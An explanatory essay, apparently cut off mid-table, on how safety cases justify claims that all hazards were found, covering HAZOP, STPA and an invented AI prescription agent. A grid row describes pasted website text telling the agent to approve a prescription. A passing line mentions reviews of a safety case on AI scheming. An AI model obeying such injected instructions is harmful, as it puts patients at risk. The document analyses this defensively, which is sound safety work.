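# How safety arguments justify the claim that all hazards have been found

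## What a claim to have found all hazards says

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, air traffic services, hospitals and armed forces now use safety cases. More recently, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

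In most safety cases, engineers list the system's hazards, then argue that they have made the risk from each one acceptably small. This argument covers only the listed hazards, so it also depends on the claim that the list is missing nothing significant. Different professions defend this completeness claim in different ways. Chemical engineers work through a plant drawing with fixed guide words (HAZOP), control engineers list the ways each command could be unsafe (STPA), and reliability analysts reason back from an accident to its causes (fault trees). Developers of AI models try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) or study the mechanism inside the network that produces a behaviour (interpretability).

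### Hazards, causes and harm

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable, and a cause is whatever puts the system into that state. For example, a stuck level switch (the cause) could let a methanol tank overflow and spread flammable vapour across the floor (the hazard). If somebody nearby is using a grinder, the vapour ignites and burns them (the harm).

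*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) defines a hazard in nearly the same way, as a state that can cause harm "without anything else needing to go wrong". Feakins and colleagues use a looser definition, "potential source of harm", under which the methanol itself would count. A plant may have a handful of dangerous substances, dozens of dangerous states and hundreds of causes, so "we found all the hazards" means little until the team says which of these it was listing.

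### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a safety case as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. Arguments connect this claim to narrower claims below it. Evidence at the bottom, such as a test report or an inspection record, directly supports the narrowest claims.

Hawkins builds a small tree of this kind for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The hazard log, the engineers' running list of hazards, has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Under the top claim are three narrower claims, one for each hazard, that the engineers have reduced its risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

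Those three claims are not enough to establish the top one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument over a list is deductive (true premises guarantee the conclusion) only if there is also evidence that the list is complete. They would add completeness as a side claim next to the other three, with its own evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers counted missing statements of this kind, called side warrants, among the faults of that case.

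Hawkins then challenges the pump's argument. Allergic reaction is not in the log, although experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react to the materials. The safety case therefore contains no claim or evidence about allergic reaction, and nobody has the job of looking for it. If the engineers had instead put the risk of infection ten times too low, the case would still contain a claim and evidence that a reviewer could question, and an estimate to compare with infections reported by hospitals. Every later step starts from the log, so none involves searching for hazards missing from it.

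A badly underestimated common hazard could easily hurt more patients than a rare one that everybody overlooked. But the ordinary working of the safety case can correct an underestimate, while it can't correct the omission of a hazard nobody identified.

Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" (quoted in Hawkins). Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

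### The two premises of a completeness claim

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) divides what he calls the completeness question into two parts: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? A proof can sometimes answer it, as when an engineer proves that a formal design meets its written specification. But that proof doesn't show whether the specification was adequate, which is also a completeness question. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) advises teams to state an objective criterion, show that they have identified every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion leaves out.

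Any completeness claim divides along the same line, into two premises:

- **Coverage:** the analysts examined every item in a stated list or space.
- **Adequacy:** the stated list or space contains every way in which the harm can come about.

If the analysts examined everything on their list, and the list contains every way the harm can come about, then they examined every way the harm can come about. This inference is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises, which are rarely equally doubtful.

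The insulin pump's engineers examined all three hazards in the log, so the coverage premise is true. But the log omits allergic reaction, so the adequacy premise is false. More work on those three hazards, however good, would strengthen only the case for coverage.

An auditor can check coverage by comparing the list with the records of the analysis. Judging adequacy means comparing the list with the world, which requires knowledge of pumps, patients and materials. Adequacy also depends on which harm the claim covers. If the engineers claimed only to have found the ways a wrong dose of insulin disturbs blood sugar, "too low" and "too high" would be adequate. That claim would be much easier to defend, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the pump is safe for routine use.

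### Taylor's work at Risø

An earlier form of this distinction appears in Danish work on chemical plants. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from the Risø National Laboratory, Taylor (1981) asked that analysts know exactly which types of hazard they had found and which remained uninvestigated. Taylor wrote that engineers had until then lacked a theoretical framework for discussing the problem. Taylor's request is more modest than asking analysts to find every hazard, and it is more useful to readers of the analysis because they learn where the search stopped.

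A year later, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, reported on a unit that separated methanol from another product at the Danish company Grindsted Products. They defined completeness in two ways. One is the proportion of potential sources of risk that the analysis finds. The other is the proportion of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss, so missing a source of very small expected loss barely lowers completeness. Nobody can calculate either proportion without knowing all the hazards. The team recognised this and proposed three other ways to assess completeness: comparing the analysis with another method that is complete within well-defined limits, with case histories from similar plants, or, later, with experience of running the plant.

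They sorted omissions into two classes that match the two premises well. The first is a failure of coverage, in which the analysts applied a method improperly, usually because they lacked information. The second is a failure of adequacy, in which the method systematically excluded the problem. The team's HAZOP forms covered disturbances such as temperature, pressure and level in each vessel, but not the height of the equipment. The team's example of a hazard missed for this reason is methanol escaping by backflow from a riser through a pump. The HAZOP also didn't use the operating procedure, so it missed many hazards in which an operator forgets a step and a valve stays open.

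That second gap was large. HAZOP found 35% of the roughly 200 significant hazards identifiable from the diagrams. A study of possible operator errors brought the total to 99%, a hazard tree to 99.5%, and the safety officer's checks to 100%. The last figure is 100% only because the calculation assumes that all of these hazards had been found by then. Commissioning, the trial running of the finished plant, then revealed about twenty more hazards that no inspection of a diagram could have shown, which lowered the combined score of the desk methods to about 90%. The account is interim and covers a single, heavily automated plant, so the percentages may not apply to other plants.

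### Four kinds of support

People usually support a claim of completeness with a list that is exhaustive by construction, a good process, a sample of tests, a search that stopped finding new hazards, or a combination of these.

A list is exhaustive by construction when no other item is logically possible. For example, a dose must be too low, right or too high. The Risø team used a list of ten ways an operator's action can go wrong, including being too early, too late, omitted, or done to the wrong object, and called the list logically complete. Ladkin takes this idea furthest. The analyst writes down every object, property and relation in a description of the system, and then considers every hazard that this vocabulary can express. For a mobile-phone protocol, Ladkin's group began by specifying only a queue, with one operation to add an item and one to remove it. They refined this specification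 step by step into the real algorithm and proved each refinement correct, so any doubt about completeness concerned only the original queue specification.

This is the strongest support for coverage that anyone has. It amounts to proof within its vocabulary, but it cannot prove that the vocabulary is rich enough. The Risø team applied its ten errors to each step of the normal procedure, but missed one action because it had not analysed recovery from a fault. The team afterwards recommended extra questions about stopping a step, restarting it and shutting down. Adding "other" to the bottom of any list makes it exhaustive, and so adequate, but coverage is lost because nobody can examine "other".

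An argument from process holds that competent people followed a sound method, with enough time and a proper review. This can prove only that conditions for finding hazards were good. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, which gives guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, warns that success varies with the analyst's experience, the chosen method, and the time and resources available. Small changes in method may matter a great deal. When the Risø team added a printed list of common causes to its forms, it recorded 19 potential disturbances, compared with 9 in an earlier analysis of similar vessels. The team had also learned from the earlier analysis, so the increase can't be credited to the list alone. But the earlier analysis was also respectable work, and an argument from process would have supported it just as well.

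A sample of tests can show that failures are rare among cases like those in the sample, and a larger sample can support a claim that they are rarer still. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant for which analysts predict one accident in a million years, and observe that forty years without an accident are negligible evidence for the prediction. If the true rate were a thousand times worse, one accident in a thousand years, the plant would still have a 96% chance of going forty years without an accident. And if a hazard arises only in conditions that the testers never sample, even a million tests without a failure provide no evidence about whether it exists.

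Finally, analysts may report that they kept looking and found nothing new. This can prove that a particular search has stopped turning up hazards. It is also decent evidence that continuing the same search would waste money, which is all a manager needs to know for some decisions. But it falls far short of showing that all hazards have been found, as the Risø figures illustrate. After the study of operator errors, the hazard tree and the safety officer's checks each added about half a percentage point, or roughly one hazard. A plot of those figures would have levelled off without including the twenty hazards from commissioning.

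### When the argument is only rhetorical

An argument for completeness is rhetorical when no finding could count against it, or when it uses evidence of coverage as if it were evidence of adequacy. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe a broader, related problem in which safety activities give people unwarranted assurance. They find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work, so we need not assume bad faith.

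Bloomfield and Rushby supply a way to test for it. Evidence, they argue, has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how probable it would be if c were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence that points the other way. Let c be the claim that the pump's hazard log is complete, and let e be the report that engineers have dealt with every hazard in the log. A diligent team would produce that report whether or not the log was complete. If its probability is 0.9 either way, the measure is 0. Now let e be the report that a second team, working from hospital incident records without seeing the log, found nothing to add to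 it. If the probability of this report is 0.9 when the log is complete and 0.3 when it is not, the measure is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. These numbers are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high". The exercise is still useful because whoever makes the claim has to say what the evidence would have looked like if the claim were false.

The second team's report is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the list. So are the Risø team's comparisons with other methods, other plants and later experience, any of which could have revealed a missed hazard. One part of Hawkins's own defence of the pump's log argues that qualified people followed a rigorous, well-defined and reviewed process, but this could have been true even while the log lacked allergic reactions. The other part requires a system through which users report new hazards. Those reports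 could refute the claim, but by then the pump is in use and a missed hazard may already have harmed a patient.

For AI models, even listing the hazards is difficult. Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) should identify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a full list before operation is infeasible, because new capabilities and risks are discovered only after testing that resembles deployment.

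### An invented example: the prescription agent

The following system is invented. An AI agent, which runs on a general-purpose language model, handles patients' requests to renew prescriptions for 20 drugs. It works in four stages:

1. **Conversation:** the patient asks for a renewal and answers the agent's questions.
2. **Record lookup:** the agent retrieves the patient's diagnoses, current medicines and recent test results.
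3. **Decision:** the agent takes one of three actions. It approves the request, refuses it, or passes it to a physician.
4. **Order:** an approved renewal goes to the pharmacy.

Two safeguards check an approval before it becomes an order. An interaction checker, which is a conventional program, compares the drug with the patient's other recorded medicines and blocks combinations that its fixed rules list as dangerous. A physician then reviews the approval and can stop it. Both safeguards rely on the same patient record as the agent.

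The harm is an injury to a patient, either from taking an unsuitable drug or from going without one the patient needs. A pharmacy order for an unsuitable drug is a hazard, and it leads to harm if the patient collects and takes the drug. One possible cause of the hazard is a patient record that lacks last month's diagnosis of kidney disease.

Suppose the developer draws a grid of 20 drugs by 3 actions, and a team of pharmacists examines all 60 cells for ways each action could be wrong for some patient. The developer then writes that the analysis covers every action the agent can take on every drug it handles. The analysis does cover the whole grid. But a patient renewing a blood thinner mentions a tooth extraction next week and asks whether to stop the tablets first. The agent wrongly says yes, then correctly approves the renewal. The patient stops the tablets and has a stroke. The interaction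 checker had nothing to block, and the physician saw a correct approval. None of the 60 cells contains the advice, because giving advice was not one of the three actions. The developer can add it as a fourth and examine 80 cells, but the adequacy premise will then need evidence for the new grid, as it did for the old one.

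## Listing deviations from the intended design with HAZOP

The pharmacists' grid listed only the three actions the developer intended the agent to take. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) also starts from what the designers intended, but the team then checks each part of the design for ways it could depart from that intention.

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates its beginnings to 1964, when an ICI division applied "method study", a way of questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. ICI was building much larger plants than before and having trouble with them. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of start-up. ICI tried the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the Chemical Industries Association published a guide to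 it in 1977. The international standard is IEC 61882, whose 2016 edition replaced the first edition of 2001, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017).

### How a team carries out a HAZOP

The team includes engineers from several disciplines, an independent leader who knows the method, and usually a scribe. They work from a drawing of the plant's pipes, vessels and instruments:

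1. Divide the design into nodes, which are sections small enough to discuss one at a time, such as a pipe or a vessel.
2. State the design intent of a node, meaning what it should do.
3. Combine a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word to form a deviation. "Flow" and "no" make "no flow".
4. Ask what could cause the deviation and what its consequences would be.
5. List the safeguards already in the design, and recommend a change if they are not enough.
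6. Repeat for the remaining guide words, parameters and nodes.

HAZOP has seven basic guide words. "No" means none of the intent happens, and "more" and "less" mean changes in amount. "As well as" means the intent happens along with something extra, and "part of" means only some of it happens. "Reverse" means the opposite of the intent happens, and "other than" means something different happens instead.

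Reverse flow in the pipe that fed the methanol mixture into the Risø distillation unit would blow methanol vapour back into the feed tank, so Taylor and colleagues added a U-shaped liquid trap. "As well as" leads the team to ask what else might arrive with the mixture, and in operation the feed contained more water than expected. "Less flow" is vaguer. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, ask whether it means 70% or 20% of the usual value. The two could have different causes and consequences, but both go in the same cell of the HAZOP table.

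The HAZOP of that unit took four people about five hours of meetings and led to 12 design changes. Later design work would have led to about half of them anyway, though probably at greater cost. One change took less than a minute to make with a pencil and eraser. A HAZOP can easily pay for itself without finding every hazard, so its popularity in industry is not evidence that it is complete.

### A grid for the prescription agent

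Each of the prescription agent's four stages can be a node. Suppose the developer chooses four parameters: the information a stage uses, the action it takes, the patient it concerns, and its timing. With seven guide words, that makes 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 cells. Here are five of them.

| Node, parameter and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
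| Conversation, information, as well as | The agent receives an instruction to approve along with the patient's answers | The patient pastes in text from a website | The agent approves an unsuitable drug | Interaction checker and physician |
| Record lookup, patient, other than | The agent retrieves somebody else's record | Two patients share a name | The agent approves a drug that suits the other patient | None, because both safeguards use the same record |
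| Decision, action, no | The agent never decides | The connection drops after the lookup | The patient runs out of tablets | None, because both safeguards check only approvals |
| Decision, action, reverse | The agent refuses a renewal that it should approve | The agent mistakes an old side effect for a current one | The patient goes without a needed drug | None, because both safeguards check only approvals |
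| Order, action, more | The pharmacy receives the order twice | The agent resends it after a delay | The patient gets a double supply and may take too much | None, because both safeguards act before the order |

The HAZOP is already better than the grid of 20 drugs by 3 actions, because the pharmacists who examined those 60 cells had no prompt to consider a duplicate order or an unanswered request. It also shows that neither safeguard in the design protects a patient who wrongly goes without a drug.

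Other cells are nearly meaningless, such as the reverse of a patient. Crawley recalls that HAZOP teams in the 1980s tended to apply every guide word to every parameter, even when the combination made no sense, and that members used to this often objected if the leader left any out. The guide that Crawley helped write in 2000 recommends choosing the sensible combinations beforehand. This saves time and attention, but the completeness claim then depends on the judgement of whoever removed the other cells. If the developer cuts the 112 cells to 70, a reviewer needs a reason for each of the 42 omissions.

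### The work that "other than" leaves to the team

The grid does have a cell for the advice that led to the stroke. The agent collected the renewal request correctly and also told the patient to stop the tablets, so the deviation belongs under conversation, action, "as well as". But when the team reaches that cell, it has only the question of what the agent might do besides collecting the request. One team might think of medical advice. Another might write that the agent could be rude, agree that this is minor, and move on. Both teams could truthfully record that they had examined the cell.

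"Other than" is broader still. At any node, either the intended action happens or something else does, so the guide word logically covers every deviation. The agent's grid has 16 "other than" cells, one for each pair of node and parameter. They make the grid exhaustive only in the way that a final "other" entry makes a list exhaustive. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that some guide words have "a catch-all quality which is hard to do justice to".

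### The completeness argument

Written out in full, the argument that a HAZOP has found every hazard needs three premises:

- Every hazard involves a deviation from the stated intent at some node.
- The grid contains every such deviation, and the team examined every cell.
- For each deviation, the team recognised every significant cause and consequence.

Guide words can support the claim about deviations well. Rushton and colleagues credit HAZOP with considering a highly complete set of deviations, but add that the team may still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of one of them. Taylor and colleagues call the procedure "internally complete", at least for its starting points, which are the disturbances possible in a plant model built from energy balances, mass balances and material properties. But harm comes about through a whole chain, from a cause through a deviation to an injury.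 One cell can contain dozens of these chains, so even a perfect record of 112 examined cells does not establish the adequacy premise.

Crawley describes a tank collapse that shows how hard the causes of a deviation can be to find. Two water tanks on an offshore platform shared a vent pipe. Water collected at a low point in the pipe and briefly sealed it, a vacuum formed, and one tank collapsed. Low pressure is an obvious deviation for a tank, but the investigators needed a HAZOP of the connected drawings to work out its cause, even though they already knew that the tank had collapsed. Crawley thinks that a HAZOP before the accident would probably have missed this cause.

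For the 1985 dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts study the same object independently and compared their results. Suokas concluded that many omissions arise because the search in a HAZOP is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. An analyst can work through the cells mechanically but has no such procedure for thinking of causes.

HAZOP partly makes up for this with redundancy. If the team doesn't think of missing test results under "part of" at the record lookup, it may think of them under "less information" at the decision. Rushton and colleagues call this "two bites of the cherry", but warn that people can get bored by the repetition and propose fewer causes.

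The premise that every hazard involves a deviation fails when the intent itself is dangerous. Suppose the developer intends the agent to renew lithium for anyone who has had a blood test in the past year, although these patients need tests every few months. An agent that follows this rule perfectly does not deviate from the intent. The team might still notice the mistake while stating the intent. Crawley reports a HAZOP of a written procedure for a batch process that found the procedure itself to be dangerous. But the guide words are designed to find departures from a rule, so noticing a bad rule depends more on who takes part in the study.

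Some hazards also affect several nodes at once. Primatech recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, for events such as a flood or a power cut. The prescription agent would need a global node for an update to its language model, which could suddenly change all four stages.

### What companies record

Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned a study of whether anyone could check the quality of HAZOPs in offshore safety cases, which regulations had required since 1992. As part of the study, Rushton and colleagues sent a questionnaire to ten companies that operated offshore installations and interviewed contacts at seven of them. Because the sample was small and deliberately varied, they reported answers in bands, from "a small minority" to "a large majority", rather than as counts.

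Only a minority of the companies recorded an entry for every guide word, including those for which the team found no hazard. Another minority recorded all the hazards they found, and a small minority recorded only items that needed action. If the record has no entry for a guide word, a reviewer cannot tell whether the team discussed it and found nothing or skipped it. Most of these companies therefore did not keep the records needed to audit coverage, which ought to be the easy premise to audit. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermined the prospects for quality assurance, but added that a fuller record doesn't necessarily mean a better study.

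A large majority of the companies had also changed the published HAZOP guidelines in their own ways, so two companies that reported carrying out a HAZOP could have followed different procedures. A minority had no way of auditing or testing their procedure. The survey is more than thirty years old, and recording software and later guides may have improved practice, but a reviewer can still ask for the complete grid, including the cells where the team found nothing.

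Even a full HAZOP record doesn't show how hard the team thought. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes an eight-day HAZOP that covered 71 drawings, at an average of 49 minutes each. Senior safety engineers whom Turner surveyed agreed that such workshops usually speed up as they go on. The speed-up may be harmless, since Taylor and colleagues found that teams review later vessels faster because many problems recur. Fatigue may also cause it, and Crawley says fatigue can overtake a team in under five minutes.

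Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, applied failure analysis to the workshop itself, dividing it into 25 steps and listing 42 ways they could go wrong. Six of these were incorrect diagnoses, the most common type. A team may repeat some steps hundreds or thousands of times, so small error rates add up. If a team has a 1% chance of mishandling each of the agent's 112 cells, and the errors are independent, it has about a 68% chance of mishandling at least one (1 − 0.99^112).

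A team can also lose track of a hazard it has already found. In the last days of testing the distillation unit, Taylor and colleagues discovered that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. They had noticed the general problem during design, but the action sheet was ambiguous, and a partial fix had made it look solved.

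### Seventeen sources of error and omission

Wu and Lind's review, written at the Technical University of Denmark, lists 17 reasons why a HAZOP may miss a credible hazard or misjudge it. The list comes from Qadir's 2014 fault tree of the HAZOP process, with examples from investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. The examples include a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 people, a 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illinois that killed five, and a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California.

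| Source of error or omission | Accidents cited as examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Inherent limits of the method | – |
| 2. Hazard outside the scope of work | – |
| 3. Too little time or money | – |
| 4. Limited expertise or industry knowledge | T2 Laboratories, BP Amoco |
| 5. Unsuitable method | – |
| 6. Outdated or inaccurate drawing | Petrolia oleum release |
| 7. Ignoring past incidents | Texas City, Richmond, Formosa, BP Amoco |
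| 8. Relying on a safeguard that is not independent | Richmond, Petrolia |
| 9. Relying on a safeguard that nobody maintains | Texas City, Richmond |
| 10. Mistake in the analysis | Richmond |
| 11. Wrong safe operating limits | BP Amoco |
| 12. Ignoring human factors | Texas City, Formosa, Petrolia |
| 13. Ignoring external events such as earthquakes | – |
| 14. Missing data on process safety or equipment condition | Petrolia |
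| 15. Ignoring start-up, shutdown and other non-routine operation | Texas City, BP Amoco |
| 16. Skipping a valid guide word | Formosa |
| 17. Skipping a key process variable | Sterigenics |

Regulators cited Formosa for leaving out key guide words for batch processes. A reviewer could have caught this failure of coverage by comparing the worksheets with the standard list of guide words. The analysts at Texas City did not consider start-up and shutdown at all, so even perfect worksheets for normal operation would not have covered them. The analysts at Richmond missed the mechanism by which sulfur compounds corroded the pipe.

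Two alarms at Texas City did not work. A team may list a hazard correctly and then dismiss it because the drawing shows an alarm, even though that alarm does not work in the plant. A more complete list of hazards would not correct this mistake.

Ignoring past incidents is the only source matched to all three accidents. It is also one of the easiest to remedy, because incident records come from outside the grid and can reveal what it lacks. However, the matches were made after famous accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how often each source undermines an ordinary HAZOP. There may also be more than 17 sources.

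### How much HAZOPs find

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, 51 of them from seven Finnish process plants and the rest from a data bank. They then judged which contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying HAZOP and three other methods to the whole plant. The overall score was 0.55 out of 1. It was 0.66 for physical factors, 0.49 for human factors, and 0.33 for management and information factors. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

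These scores combine four methods, so HAZOP alone may have done better or worse. They are also judgements about hypothetical analyses, and an accident's causes tend to look easier to foresee once somebody has written them down. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that retrospective studies of incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

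The desk methods used on the Risø distillation unit, which included HAZOP, together reached about 90%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. Taylor and colleagues counted hazards that somebody had noticed by the end of commissioning, most of them visible in the diagrams. Suokas and Pyy counted contributors to events that had happened, which overrepresent whatever earlier analyses had failed to find or control. A safety case shouldn't use either number as an estimate of its own HAZOP's completeness, and neither gives any reason to presume that a competent HAZOP finds everything.

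*Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a conference abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites a US offshore regulator's finding that hazard identification was a contributing cause in 13% of 1,443 incidents. That figure is compatible with analysts missing half of the important scenarios, because many incidents involve hazards that were already known.

In the most recent measurement, *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs at similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the plant drawings, to check whether the teams had listed the alarms, automatic shutdowns and relief valves shown there. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and the consistency of the method, and it tended to improve when teams later repeated the study. This check is practical because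 the drawings supply the right answers, but it measures only whether teams listed the safeguards already in the design. A safeguard that the designers should have included but didn't can't lower the score.

Software can do the tedious work of tracing deviations through a model of a plant. Taylor's *Automated HAZOP revisited* (2017) draws on more than 30 years of using such tools, including several full-scale validation studies. It found that they significantly improved quality when teams combined them with manual HAZOP, and modestly improved efficiency. Used alone, the tools can produce many incorrect or useless scenarios. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one older system were correct and useful, although developers of other systems claimed much better results. By comparison, about 90% of the hazards that people identified at the distillation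 unit still appeared significant after construction. Pasman and Rogers also relay a warning from Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when HAZOP began, that a team member may know of a dangerous condition that no drawing shows.

### Baybutt's criticisms and the practitioners' reply

In a 2015 critique of HAZOP, the process safety specialist Paul Baybutt argued that the team can get any ingredient of the grid wrong or leave it incomplete, including the design intents, the parameters, the guide words and the events that start an accident. The order of work is also awkward, because people tend to think from cause to effect, while a HAZOP team starts in the middle, with a deviation, and has to reason in both directions. Pasman and Rogers conclude from the critique that even after a laborious HAZOP, the team can't be sure it has found all the important scenarios. Cameron, Mannan and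 colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, agree that the method doesn't guarantee completeness, and call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

Some practitioners reply that the fault is usually in how companies use the method. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute, which has led many thousands of HAZOPs, says that a good HAZOP finds most accident scenarios before an accident happens, and nearly all of the major ones. Its conditions for a good HAZOP include an experienced leader, expert team members, up-to-date drawings, and separate analysis of the steps in start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation. The consultancy says that when a HAZOP has missed a scenario, it is usually because the client would not agree to a HAZOP of start-up.

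The analysts at Texas City did not consider start-up, and the HAZOP of the distillation unit left out the operating procedure. Rushton and colleagues also thought that some offshore procedures dealt poorly with non-routine operation.

But the reply doesn't account for everything. Wu and Lind do not connect the Richmond fire with start-up or shutdown. Suokas and Pyy found maintenance errors and misdiagnosis hard to identify even when they assumed that analysts had covered the whole plant. The list of conditions is also so long that an investigator could nearly always find one that a failed HAZOP did not meet. The claim would be more convincing if an independent reviewer confirmed before operation that a set of HAZOPs met the conditions, and somebody then counted the later accidents that the HAZOPs had missed.

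### Systems without a stated intent

A HAZOP team can recognise a deviation only if somebody has specified what should happen. This was already difficult for the distillation unit, which processed material in batches, because a temperature that was normal at one stage was wrong at another. Taylor and colleagues first had to analyse the 15-step operating procedure to learn what was normal at each stage. A general-purpose language model has no comparable procedure. Its developer may describe the character and limits it should have, but has not specified the right response to every request and may not know everything the model can do.

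One way around this is to state a very general intent, such as "help the user without causing harm". Every harmful response is then a deviation, so the premise that every hazard involves a deviation is true by definition. But the team learns nothing from this, because applying the guide word "other than" to that intent only repeats the original question of how the model could hurt somebody.

Another option is to observe the model and treat its usual behaviour as the intent. A team could then detect changes, for instance after an update. But if the model has always given confident advice about stopping medicines, that advice counts as intended, and the team will not find it by applying the guide words. The description also omits abilities that nobody has yet seen the model use. Dividing the inside of the model into nodes is similarly difficult, because nobody designed the layers of a neural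 network for separate purposes that a team could write down.

The most promising option is to write the intent for one use of the model. The prescription agent's developer could require the agent to ask only eight approved questions during the conversation and say nothing else about treatment. Advice about a blood thinner is then a clear deviation, and the team can ask what would cause it and what would stop it. The developer could also limit the agent to choosing from those eight questions and have a conventional program display the text. The language model might still be able to generate dangerous advice, but that advice could no longer reach a patient through the conversation.

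This makes the HAZOP much easier to defend, but it also narrows the claim. The argument covers only an agent that asks eight questions and takes three actions, and it holds only if the conventional program blocks everything else. If the developer later lets patients ask their own questions, the grid will still have 112 cells, but the team will have to fill them in again for an agent whose possible answers nobody has listed.

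## Listing unsafe control actions with STPA

A HAZOP team may miss an intention that was dangerous from the start, such as the prescription agent's rule about lithium. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead start with the harm and ask which commands in the system, intended or not, could cause it. They can therefore list renewing lithium for a patient last tested eleven months ago as an unsafe command, even though the rule allows it.

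Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed STPA since about 2004. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that the aviation, defence and car industries use it widely, but chemical companies still mostly use HAZOP.

### Accidents in which every part worked

Leveson argues for a new method because fault trees and other older techniques assume that accidents happen when a component, such as a valve or an operator, fails. Leveson accepts that many accidents still happen this way, but argues that in a growing number, each part works as designed and the interaction between parts causes harm. Software is one reason, since a program doesn't wear out like a pump and runs as it was written. Leveson writes that most losses involving software come from wrong or incomplete requirements, and checking the program against those requirements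 would not reveal the problem.

One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and formed gas, although everyone had believed the two could not react. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Until then, the protection system and the relief devices had worked as designed.

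The explosion is a good argument against looking only for broken parts. It is a weaker argument against HAZOP, because HAZOP also covers deviations, as Leveson acknowledges, and "more pressure" is an ordinary deviation. The false belief about the catalyst would have hampered any method. It had once been true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. An STPA team that shared the belief could still have listed "the operator adds heat while the pressure is rising" as an unsafe command, because listing it doesn't require knowing why the pressure is rising. It is impossible to say whether a team would have done so before the explosion.

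### The four steps

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives a clear example from the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. The plant stores spent fuel in a pool of water, and if the main cooling fails, a backup system pumps in more water to replace what boils away. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Koivisto chose one loss, melting of the fuel. The two hazards were that the water boils down to the top of the fuel and that something clogs a cooling channel.
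2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of every person and device that gives commands. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. At Loviisa, the shift supervisor asks a field operator to connect a water source, the operator opens valves by hand, and instruments report the water level.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe, meaning that it could lead to one of the hazards.
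4. Describe loss scenarios, which explain why somebody would give an unsafe command or why a correct command would have no effect. The field operator might connect an empty tank because the instructions are wrong. Or the operator might connect the right source, but air in the pipe wrecks the pump.

In the third step, the analysts ask the same four questions about every command. Here they are for the prescription agent's command to approve a renewal.

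| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving it | The agent doesn't approve a drug that the patient needs, and the patient runs out |
| Giving it | The agent approves a drug that the patient's kidney disease makes dangerous |
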